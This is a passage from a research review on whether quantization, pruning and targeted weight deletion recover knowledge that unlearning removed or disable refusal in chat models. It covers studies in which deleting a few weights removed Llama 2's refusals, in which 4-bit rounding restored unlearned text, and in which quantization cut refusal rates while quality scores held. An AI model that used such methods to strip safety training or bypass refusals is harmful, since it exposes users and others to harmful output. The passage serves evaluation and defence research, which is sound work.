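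On this account, the rounded unlearned model has nearly the same weights as the rounded original, so it retains nearly the same knowledge. This also seems to explain why unlearning survives 8-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and concludes that the forgotten knowledge returns when most weights round to their original values.

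### Most weights can match while the update survives

That conclusion needs another step. The following arithmetic uses invented numbers and does not come from any of these papers.

The half-interval figures apply to a weight in the middle of its interval. A weight near the edge can cross with a tiny push. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, a shift of δ that is smaller than Δ will carry it across a boundary with probability |δ|/Δ. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.1, which makes the 4-bit step 0.0125, and unlearning shifts each weight by 0.0001. The share of weights that change their rounded value is

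0.0001 / 0.0125 = 0.8%

The other 99.2% round to exactly the same value as in the original model. But each weight that crosses moves by a whole step, so the average shift after rounding is

0.008 × 0.0125 = 0.0001

which is the same as before. Out of 1,000 weights, eight move by 0.0125 and the rest don't move at all. Rounding has made the update sparse and coarse without making it any smaller on average.

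Whether the update still works depends on how consistently its changes to the weights push a neuron's output in the same direction. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs, all of strength 1, and every shift pushes its output the same way, the update changes the output by 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41 before rounding. After rounding, about 33 weights have moved, and together they still change the output by 0.41 on average, give or take 0.07.

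Rounding also adds an error to every weight, whether or not unlearning changed it. This error is typically Δ/√12, or 0.0036, which is 36 times the update. But errors in different weights mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.23 for the whole neuron, which is still smaller than the coordinated update. If the shifts instead pushed the output up and down at random, the update would contribute only about 0.006, far less than the rounding error.

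The arithmetic shows that matching most of the original weights isn't enough to bring back the original behaviour. It doesn't prove that unlearning should survive rounding, because real updates fall somewhere between these cases and errors in a full model pass through dozens of layers.

### What measurements of the weights show

Mishra and Mehreen compared a model's original weights with its weights after unlearning by gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set. The weights changed by about 0.00003 on average. Before any further rounding, 83% of them were already identical, probably because ordinary 16-bit storage had rounded away the smallest changes. Even so, the unlearned model did not reproduce the news it had been trained to forget.

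They then rounded both models and counted how many weights matched.

| Precision | One step size for the whole model | One step size per weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 87.19% | 83.44% |
| 8 bits | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4 bits | 100.00% | 99.94% |

Zhang and colleagues take the 4-bit figures as proof that rounding reverses unlearning, but the 8-bit figures are harder to explain this way. About 99% of the original and unlearned models' weights also matched after 8-bit rounding, yet they found that the same method's forgetting survived almost unchanged. The differences in the remaining 1% were apparently enough to keep the news content hidden.

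The 4-bit figures are also less informative than they look, because the whole model shared one step size of 0.268. Most weights in a model like this are only a few hundredths in size, so nearly all of them would round to one or two values regardless of how unlearning had changed them. Practical 4-bit methods avoid this by giving each small block of weights its own step size.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (a 2026 paper on layer-selective unlearning) found that in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, only 0.7% of the updated weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step under gradient ascent and 0.9% under NPO, both with a retain set. These figures are close to the 0.8% in the arithmetic but measure something different, since a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it with a much smaller move. The median move under gradient ascent was 0.31 of a half-step. If the weights are spread evenly between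 boundaries, at least 8% of them should then change their rounded value. The share of weights whose rounded value changes is therefore uncertain, and may be much larger than the half-step count suggests.

A low learning rate is so far only a partial explanation for why rounding reverses the unlearning but spares the knowledge. MUSE's developers taught the original model the Harry Potter novels with the same learning rate that Zhang and colleagues later used to remove them, and for the same number of passes through the data. If rounding erased every change made with small training steps, it should have erased the novels too, but the rounded original still scored 85.3 for copying. Learning the novels may have moved the weights further than unlearning them did, because no retain-set constraint limited the changes. Measuring both sets of changes would show whether it did.

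### Return to the original, or a fragile block

The recovery has two plausible explanations. Rounding may erase the unlearning update and return the model to something close to the original. Or the update may largely survive but be so fragile that any disturbance as large as rounding would break it.

Wang and colleagues favour the second. They measure how well the forgetting holds with a loss, which is low when the forgetting is intact. If rounding adds an error e to the weights, the loss changes by approximately

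gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the slope of the loss at the unlearned weights and H describes its curvature. For random errors that average zero, the slope term also averages zero. The curvature term does not, and if each weight's error has variance s², it averages ½s² times the sum of H's diagonal entries. So when the loss curves steeply upward around the unlearned model, even random errors will tend to destroy the forgetting.

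One experiment examined the curvature by moving the weights of a model that had been trained to forget news text in two random directions and plotting the losses. The forgetting loss rose much more steeply than the loss on retained text. Random directions don't tend to lead back to the original model, so this is evidence that the block is fragile. The evidence is limited because the plot covers one case and doesn't measure how much of the news the model could reproduce.

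Both explanations predict that 4-bit rounding will undo more of the unlearning than 8-bit rounding, because its rounding step is sixteen times wider, which erases more small changes and causes larger errors. Both can also explain why the rounded unlearned model behaves so much like the rounded original. An experiment that separates the update from the rounding error could distinguish the two explanations.

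Let W be the original weights, D the unlearning update and Q the rounding operation. The part of the update left after rounding is D′ = Q(W + D) − Q(W). These pieces give four models:

| | Whole update, D | Update left after rounding, D′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights, W** | The unlearned model, which forgets | Test 1: W + D′ |
| **Rounded original, Q(W)** | Test 2: Q(W) + D | The rounded unlearned model, which remembers |

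Test 1 includes the damage to the update but not the general rounding error, while test 2 includes the general error but leaves the update intact. If the knowledge returns only in test 1, rounding has ruined the update. If it returns only in test 2, the update is fragile and the general error has broken it. If it returns in both, either kind of damage is enough to bring it back. If it returns in neither, the recovery requires both.

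An evaluator who has the unlearned model but not the original can run a simpler test by adding random errors to the weights, of the same size as the rounding errors. Random errors don't systematically reverse the unlearning update, so if they restore the knowledge about as well as rounding does, the block on that knowledge is probably fragile. The evaluator would need to try several random draws, because a single one could succeed or fail by luck.

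Under either explanation, the recovered text was already in the weights, but a compression test would fail under different conditions. If rounding works by erasing small updates, a developer could defeat the test by making larger ones. If it works by breaking a fragile block on recalling the text, the developer would need unlearning that survives changes to the weights. Researchers have since designed unlearning methods based on each approach.

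### Pruning and low-rank truncation

Two small projects from 2026, each a newcomer's first research in the field, extended the test to other kinds of compression. Both measured the probability a model gave to the correct answers on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, but their results disagree in important ways.

The first project used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 0.992 and the never-taught model 0.104. The project rounded the weights and also pruned those closest to zero. SimNPO in the table is a simplified version of NPO.

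| Unlearning method | Before compression | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

For every unlearning method, pruning 20% of the weights restored more of the unlearned knowledge than rounding to 4 bits did. In the gradient-ascent model, pruning also raised a general usefulness score from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the 0.648 of a model that was never taught the material. SimNPO had changed the weights about twice as much as gradient ascent had, which is consistent with rounding undoing less of its unlearning.

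The second project found much less recovery in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For a model unlearned with NPO, 4-bit rounding raised the score from 0.209 to 0.353, compared with 0.881 for the original model. Pruning worked best at 20%, where it recovered 42% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Models unlearned with SimNPO or trained to say "I don't know" recovered at most 3% of the gap under any compression that left them usable. The NPO result is also hard to interpret because that model had not fully forgotten the authors before compression, when its score was already well above the never-taught model's 0.116.

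This project also tried low-rank truncation, which breaks each weight matrix into simple components and drops the least important ones. Keeping 99% of the components halved the model's general usefulness and lowered its score on the authors it had been trained to forget, and keeping fewer left the model unusable.

The two projects' results conflict most clearly on SimNPO, because both tested it. After 30% pruning, the larger model recovered nearly all of the unlearned knowledge, while the smaller one recovered almost none. The projects used different models and trained them separately with each method, so either difference could explain the conflict. The second project also ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell how much its results would vary.

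In the first project, pruning 20% of the weights restored almost all the knowledge in two of the three models, even though it left the other 80% exactly as unlearning had set them. The block may have been fragile, but the project also found that unlearning had made many of its largest changes in the smallest weights. In one type of layer, 76% of the weights that gradient ascent had changed most were among the smallest 10%, so pruning may have removed the update itself. The storage format may partly explain this pattern, because common 16-bit formats space their values more finely near zero. A tiny change that would be rounded away in a large weight can therefore still alter a small one.

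Both projects measured the probability of a known answer, which can rise even if the model still can't produce that answer. The second project checked this by having rounded and pruned versions of the NPO model write answers to 20 questions about the forgotten authors. Neither version produced the forgotten names, book titles or awards. Zhang and colleagues scored text that their models wrote, so their results are stronger evidence that a user could recover the forgotten material.

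## Deleting selected weights to find what holds a behaviour back

The pruning in those unlearning projects removed the smallest weights, regardless of their function. With targeted pruning, if an evaluator restores a missing skill by removing a handful of weights, those weights were probably suppressing it. But searching for deletions that raise a score may build the skill instead of uncovering it, so how the evaluator chose the weights matters as much as the result.

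### A counting skill that returned

Jain and colleagues knew which skill to look for because they had trained the model to do it. Besides the hand-built letter counter described earlier, they trained a small language model with about 3 million weights on strings of the letters a, b and c. One of its five tasks was to count how often a given letter appeared in the last 40 positions. The letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in the rest.

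They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model soon stopped giving correct counts of a. To look for the old skill, they estimated how much deleting each neuron (here, one row of a weight matrix) would reduce the model's errors at counting a. They then deleted the neurons with the largest estimated benefit all at once.

Removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the model's ability to count a's, but it made the model worse at counting b's. The wrapper account predicts both effects. If the fine-tuned model was still counting a's and then adding one, removing the neurons that did the adding would expose the old answer and spoil the new one. A linear readout trained on the model's intermediate layers also supported this account, because it could usually recover the number of a's even though the model no longer reported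 it.

The account did not hold in every setting. These results came from fine-tuning at a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining average, deleting neurons revived less of the old skill, and the readout recovered the count less well. In the hand-built counter, larger training steps changed which letter the model attended to, but only when the number of a's in the fine-tuning examples gave no clue to the number of b's, so the model had to learn a new method instead of reusing the old one. If b had been common in pretraining, the model could already count it, so fine-tuning mostly strengthened that skill and did less harm to the model's ability to count a's.

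Deletion therefore worked best after small training steps on examples that allowed a shortcut. Safety training usually also takes small steps, but experiments on a counting model can't show whether refusal examples allow a comparable shortcut.

### Refusal in Llama 2

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in real chatbots, the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2. They found that about 3% of the weights were responsible for refusal, and that these were largely separate from the weights behind general ability. Deleting the refusal weights raised the share of harmful requests that the smaller model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

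Refusal and ordinary tasks relied on some of the same weights. When the researchers removed the weights that mattered most to refusal, including the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%. The overlap makes sense, since a model has to understand a request before it can decline it.

Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, even a useless one. Their result is therefore good evidence that refusal can fail while general ability mostly survives, but it doesn't show what the model knew about the forbidden subjects. They also tested only one family of models. When they kept the refusal weights fixed and fine-tuned the rest, refusal still weakened, so a model can stop refusing even if those weights don't change.

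### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model needs to produce a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. They aimed to remove a behaviour, whereas a compression test tries to bring one back, but their study has the most careful controls of any work on targeted deletion discussed here.

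They began with harmful requests and answers, which they obtained from copies of each model with refusal disabled. For each pair they computed the loss L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the answer. Each weight W then gets the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

The second factor is the slope of the loss, or how fast L rises as the weight increases. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, a change of −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I. If a weight is 0.2 and the slope is −0.05, the score is −0.01, and deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful answer less likely. With a slope of +0.05, the score would be +0.01, and deletion would make the answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over 412 examples and considered deleting only weights with negative scores. Jain and colleagues used the same product but deleted neurons at the other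 end of the ranking, because they wanted to lower the loss on the old skill.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as a weight goes to zero and that each weight's effect is independent of the others. Neither assumption is strictly true, so the researchers had to test the deletions rather than rely on the scores.

Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. The researchers therefore scored every weight a second time on 412 harmless instructions, ignoring the sign, since a weight with any large effect on ordinary work is worth keeping. They deleted the weights in the set

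S(p, q) = top q for harmful answers − top p for harmless ones

where p and q are shares of all the weights, and the minus sign means leaving out anything that appears in both groups. They set p and q using a further 100 harmful requests and a test of factual recall.

The remaining weights made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three main models, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion weights.

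The researchers measured the effect with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores replies from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail. Nonsense scores low, whereas it could pass as compliance if they only counted refusal phrases. In the hardest main test, they disabled refusal and also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Llama's score on new requests fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, ended at 0.13 and 0.46.

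Those drops are large, but smaller than the ones on the requests used to choose the settings. On those earlier requests, the best setting that lowered Llama's factual accuracy by no more than 5 points cut its harmfulness score by 82%, compared with 48% on the new requests. The comparison is rough, because the new requests came from a different collection and the settings may not have been identical. Still, one would expect a smaller drop when researchers pick the best of many settings and then test it on new requests.

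The deletions were also unevenly effective against other attacks. When Orgad and colleagues gave the models a prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, the pruned Qwen models scored over 90% lower than the intact versions, while the pruned Llama scored only 44% lower. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the intact version.

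Pruning left general ability mostly intact, with the largest drop in instruction following. The researchers also asked harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some of the requests that models learn to refuse. The pruned Llama refused 70% of them, up from 2% before pruning. The Qwen models still answered most, but often apologized first. Standard benchmarks had not revealed this side effect.

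### Were those weights special?

A deletion this small might have its effect merely by disturbing the model. To check, the researchers instead deleted random weights, taking the same number from each weight matrix as before and matching the sizes of the original weights. Three such random selections left both harmful answers and general ability almost unchanged, so the effect depended on which weights were deleted.

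They also kept the selected weights and deleted the ones ranked just below them. This reduced harmful answers too, but by less, especially in the Qwen models under the strongest attack. The higher-ranked weights therefore mattered more, but some relevant weights ranked below the cutoff.

Another control tested whether the method could cleanly remove whatever ability it targeted. If it could, its success with harmful answers would be little evidence of how the model organizes them. Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual recall, using answers to 1,000 trivia questions, and could not isolate that ability. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in step with factual accuracy. The method therefore cannot isolate every ability, although one failed case leaves open how many others it could isolate.

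A behaviour may depend on very few weights and still be almost unaffected by deletions that don't target them, because a small random sample, like the one in the random control, will nearly always miss them. This matters for compression tests, which don't target particular behaviours. Orgad and colleagues also found that removing refusal weights from 5 to 7 neighbouring layers, 11% to 16% of each model, disabled refusal as effectively as removing them from every layer. Harmful answering was not confined to a comparably narrow range of layers. Refusal thus looks more compact than the ability it covers, so someone who knows which weights to delete can remove it easily. This doesn't show that rounding or pruning the whole model would break refusal first.

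### When the separation appears in training

The developers of OLMo 3, an open family of models, have published copies saved at successive stages of training, which let the researchers study when harmful answering becomes separable from general ability. At each stage, they recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers they could achieve without lowering accuracy on factual questions by more than 10 points. In one test they supplied the opening of a compliant answer, and in the other they also disabled refusal.

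| Training stage | Opening supplied | Opening supplied and refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Further pretraining on selected data | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 82% | 39% |
| Training to prefer better answers to worse ones | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After fine-tuning on conversations, the deletions mostly made the model refuse more. Its refusal rate in the first test rose from 46% to 96%, and the cut the deletions produced shrank from 82% to 39% when the researchers disabled refusal. From preference training onward, the cut persisted even with refusal disabled, so the deletions must have impaired the answers themselves.

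Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates harmful answering into a small, separable set of weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, fits this view, since deleting weights cut its harmful answers by at most 40% with refusal disabled. The pretrained Qwen models look like exceptions because their harmful answers were separable before any instruction training. However, they already refused many requests at that stage, and the researchers suspect that the pretraining text included some refusals.

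The evidence comes from comparing stages that differ in several ways. Preference training came later, used different data and optimized a different objective, and the researchers say only a controlled experiment could identify the cause. The 10-point allowance is also generous for models that initially answered only 33% to 45% of the factual questions correctly. With a 5-point limit, the cut was 73% after reinforcement learning and 83% after preference training.

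### Necessary, but not sufficient

Orgad and colleagues claim only that deletion establishes "necessity but not sufficiency". The model gives far fewer harmful answers without the selected weights, but those weights alone cannot produce sensible answers, because harmful answers also require grammar, facts and everything else that goes into writing. It would therefore be a mistake to call the deleted weights the place where the knowledge is stored.

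Several results support this reading. After the deletions, and with refusal bypassed, the models could still explain why a request was harmful. The score for Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. However, Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples also restored much of the harmful answering. Such a small set could hardly have taught the models five different areas of misuse, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. But the recovery was only partial. When another model graded the answers for their usefulness to a criminal, the intact models had a median score of 9 out of 10 after the same fine-tuning, while the pruned ones produced many more answers with the right headings and little substance under them. The weights were therefore necessary only to the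 model as it stood, since a little training could partly make up for their loss.

A deletion that restores a skill supports a different conclusion. If Jain and colleagues remove 10 neurons and the model then counts the letter "a" correctly, those neurons were necessary for the suppression, and the remaining weights are sufficient for the skill. This is what an evaluator wants to know, provided the skill existed before anyone chose what to delete.

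### Choosing weights is a form of learning

That condition is easy to violate. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) started with image-recognition networks whose weights were random numbers, and never changed those weights. They gave each weight a score, ran the network with only the top-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted the scores to reduce the network's errors on labelled images.

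Researchers selected 30% of the weights in a network with 69 million random weights. The selected part classified 73.3% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand categories. A fully trained network of about the same size as the selected part also scored 73.3%. With all its weights in place, the random network produced random outputs.

They explain this by the number of possible selections. If any one selection has a tiny probability q of working, the probability that none of S selections works is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows, and S is enormous in a large network. Consistent with this, they got the best accuracy on a smaller image benchmark when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range that allows the most combinations.

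The researchers created the random network's ability to recognize photographs by choosing which weights to delete. The network had not been hiding it. An evaluator who searches for deletions that improve a model's chemistry could also create an ability this way, and then mistake it for one the original model had been hiding.

Language models can also learn something new from having weights deleted. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) taught three pretrained models eleven language tasks just by learning which weights to switch off, with results comparable to fine-tuning.

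### How much a choice can carry

The size of the risk depends on how many choices the evaluator had. Choosing k weights or neurons from n can convey at most

log₂ (n choose k) bits

where "n choose k" is the number of possible selections, and a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking 10 neurons from 3,000, roughly the scale of the counting experiment, carries at most 94 bits. For a large model it is easier to use the approximation n · H(f), where f is the share of weights chosen and

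H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f)

With f = 0.03, the binary entropy H is about 0.194 bits per weight. The choice of which 3% of 7 billion weights to delete can therefore carry up to 0.194 × 7 billion, or about 1.4 billion, bits of information.

| Selection | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One of three preset amounts of pruning by size | 1.6 bits |
| 10 of 3,000 neurons | 94 bits |
| 0.001% of 8 billion weights, as in Orgad and colleagues | 1.4 million bits |
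| 30% of 69 million weights, as in Ramanujan and colleagues | 61 million bits |
| 3% of 7 billion weights, as in Wei and colleagues | 1.4 billion bits |

The last selection has room for more than twenty times as much information as the one that turned random numbers into an image classifier.

A worked case shows why small selections are safer. Suppose an evaluator tries every possible set of 10 neurons and keeps the one that does best on a four-option test of 300 questions. A model that knows nothing and guesses has a chance of at most 2^−118 of scoring 60% or more. There are fewer than 2^94 possible sets, so the chance that even one of them gets there by luck is at most

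2^94 × 2^−118 = 2^−24

or about one in 17 million. Even this absurdly thorough search could not produce a convincing score from guesses. With only 100 questions, the corresponding chance for a single model is about 2^−39, and the calculation gives no protection at all. For a selection that can carry 1.4 billion bits, the test would need more than three billion questions.

The calculation accounts for lucky guesses, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the choice of which weights to delete combines existing parts of the model into a new skill. Specifying such a choice might take very few bits if those parts are already useful.

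Pruning by size is safer still, because the rule doesn't use the behaviour under test. An evaluator who decides in advance to remove the smallest 20% of the weights adds no information about chemistry to the model. If the evaluator tries 16 settings and reports the best, that choice adds at most 4 bits of information. This is the main advantage of an untargeted test, and it partly makes up for the test's imprecision.

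### What the search had to learn from

The figures in the table are upper limits on the information a selection of weights can contain, and they are usually far too high, because a selection can't contain more information about a subject than the evaluator used in making it. Ramanujan et al. went through their training images 100 times, revising the scores each time. Jain et al. and Orgad et al. scored the weights only once and deleted the highest-scoring ones, which leaves much less opportunity to build a capability through selection.

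The content of the examples used to select weights also matters. Wei and colleagues identified refusal weights mainly from harmful requests and the model's refusals, which contain no instructions for making a weapon. If the pruned model had then given correct instructions, it could not have learned them from the selection, however many weights the selection involved. The counting experiment is more open to the objection, because the neurons were chosen for their effect on the skill the experiment was meant to revive. Where possible, an evaluator should look for the weights that produce the refusal or the wrong answer, and keep correct answers out of the search.

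When that isn't possible, held-out tasks help. New questions show whether the selection works only on the questions used to make it, and a new subject is a harder test. Orgad and colleagues tested across categories of harm. For example, they chose weights using malware requests, excluding any that also involved a breach of privacy, then deleted those weights and tested the model on privacy requests. Deletions based on one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others, which could not have happened if the selection had only fit the examples used to make it.

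### Running the same search on a never-taught model

Held-out questions can't show whether the search uncovered a general skill or created it, because the skill would work on new questions either way. To find out, the evaluator needs to run the same search on a model that never had the skill. If that model's score rises just as much, the search created the skill.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) made this comparison with BERT, an early language model from Google. They searched for a set of neurons that would let BERT perform three grammatical and labelling tasks with the other neurons removed, while training a small classifier to read off the answers. They then repeated the search with random weights in BERT's layers, and again with its stored word representations randomised too.

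| Task | Pretrained model | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Working out sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |

Without the random models, all three scores in the first column would look like good evidence that BERT had learned the task. The comparison strongly supports that conclusion for sentence structure, where pretraining adds over 30 points. For parts of speech, pretraining adds only 6 points over the model with random layers. That model still had its word representations, and the word alone is often enough to guess whether it's a noun.

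The random models learned less from selection than from full training. On sentence structure, the fully random model scored 74.5 after fine-tuning and 39.8 after selection. But 39.8 is still well above zero, and an evaluator with no comparison model would have attributed it to BERT. Cao and colleagues also found that one keep-or-delete decision for each of 72 weight matrices, 72 bits in all, was enough for high accuracy on parts of speech and sentence structure. The pretrained model evidently needed little information from the search, though the 72 bits don't include whatever the classifier learned.

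A network with random weights is a crude stand-in for a model that was never taught the skill being tested, because it lacks every other skill too. Jain and colleagues built a better stand-in for a different part of their study, in which they tried to revive a skill by retraining. They trained models to write short children's stories with or without a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. They trained this stand-in on the same kind of stories, but without twists.

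After one version of the fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in 12% of the model's stories, the same as for the never-taught model. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the never-taught model 31%. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model was apparently recovering something that the never-taught one had to learn. Most of the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on only 16 stories, but all six fine-tuned models scored higher than the never-taught one after 30 steps. By 3,000 steps, the never-taught model had reached 81% and the difference had disappeared.

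## When refusal weakens and other abilities hold

Several teams have compressed chat models by ordinary methods, which do not try to find the weights behind refusal, and counted how often the models still refuse harmful requests. When refusals fall and other scores hold, compression has not necessarily exposed a dangerous capability, because a model that stops refusing may still give useless answers. Most of these studies recorded only whether a model refused.

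### Nine cases out of 51

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether developers can skip safety testing when a compressed model still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models from four families, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. The formats were GGUF, which is common on home computers and comes in several precisions, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ.

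For each combination, Kadadekar measured quality on 735 ordinary prompts, including requests for summaries, answers to questions, code and creative writing. The main scores were BERTScore (similarity in meaning to a reference text), ROUGE-L (wording shared with the reference) and a coherence score. The safety tests included 100 plainly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak prompts (meant to get around a model's refusals), and questions about truthfulness and social bias.

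Kadadekar called a combination a hidden danger if quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this rule. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
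| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, about 3.5 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, about 2.5 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A tenth case, Mistral-7B at about 2.5 bits, missed the quality limit by a fraction of a point. No quality score gave a reliable warning. In each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Kadadekar concludes that good quality scores can't replace direct safety tests. The results support that conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence about what the models could do.

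### Keywords and judges

The refusal rates in the table come from a program that searched each reply for about 15 patterns typical of refusals. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from Kadadekar's research project, compares these rates with those from Google's Gemma 3 language model, which also classified the replies. After GPTQ, the pattern-based rate for Llama-3.2-1B fell from 93.6% to 25.5%, but Gemma 3 still classified 55.7% of replies as refusals. For phi-2, the rates were 3.2% from the program and 41.9% from Gemma 3.

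The program probably missed many refusals because their wording had changed. Kadadekar found that in the models that lost most refusals, the remaining ones were longer and began in more varied ways.

Judged refusal also fell by 44 points for Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, so wording doesn't explain every drop. But it may account for some of the smaller ones. At about 3.5 bits, the keyword count for the same model fell by 13.6 points, while judged refusal changed by no more than 8.2 points in any of the six models. On the judge's labels, that case would miss the 10-point threshold.

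Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of all the replies and 91.1% of those to plainly harmful requests. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten cases changed category. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't validate the keyword counts in the table. Both judges labeled replies only as refusals or compliance, so neither assessed whether an answer would help anyone.

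### Formats, software and templates

The change in judged refusal varies widely by format. The table shows the largest change for any model in each format, using the bit counts that Banterhearts lists.

| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Largest change in judged refusal, points |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 4.85 | 2.7 |
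| GGUF Q3_K_S | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 2.5 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 51.4 |

Bit width alone can't explain this, because GGUF models with fewer bits than AWQ and GPTQ changed far less. Banterhearts suggests that AWQ and GPTQ protect the weights that matter for general performance and let those behind refusal degrade. This is possible, but the formats also ran in different software. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists Ollama for GGUF and Hugging Face's Transformers for AWQ and GPTQ. The baselines were GGUF versions, at 16 bits for the four smaller models and 8 bits for the two largest. Each AWQ or GPTQ result therefore compares a compressed model in one program with a baseline in another.

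The change of software matters because a chat model relies on a template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Ollama normally adds it. In *Self-Quantized Phi-2 (GPTQ 4-bit) for Quality-Safety Correlation Research*, Kadadekar (2026) lists the basic generation function in Transformers for evaluation. That function continues whatever text it receives, so the evaluator's code has to add the template. Kadadekar does not report whether the two set-ups used the same template. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), an earlier synthesis from the project, lists "backend-driven template divergence" among the effects it covers.

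Leaving out the template can have a large effect even without compression. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested uncompressed Llama 2 against an attack that varies how the model samples its words. The attack succeeded 0.6% of the time with the template's markers and 27% without them. Llama 3 showed no such difference.

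The quality scores also suggest a mismatch. Llama-3.2-1B's ROUGE-L score rose by 27 points after GPTQ, and 4-bit rounding is unlikely to have made a small model that much better at ordinary tasks. Banterhearts attributes the rise to the model writing fluent harmful answers instead of short refusals, but the quality prompts were separate from the harmful requests. A different prompt format could have changed both the quality and refusal scores. Running the full-precision models in Transformers with the same prompts and counting their refusals would be a simple test of this.

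Kadadekar compared full-precision and compressed models within Transformers only on internal measurements. One was the refusal direction, the average difference in a model's internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. Its similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ model, including those with the largest losses of refusal. Measures of the model's confidence did not identify those models either. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was equally true in models that kept refusing.

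One would expect this if the change of software caused much of the fall, but it isn't proof, because a model can keep the same refusal direction and respond to it less strongly. The checkpoints may also have differed. Kadadekar made the AWQ and GPTQ versions for the study, but the paper does not say who prepared the GGUF files.

Banterhearts lists phi-2 as trained with human feedback but cites no source. The label is probably wrong, since Microsoft presented phi-2 as a base model without that training. By the keyword count, phi-2 still refused 59% of requests before compression, perhaps because its pretraining text included refusals. If so, the 55-point fall in its refusal rate would be weak evidence about whether compression removes safety training.

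### Smaller changes under matched conditions

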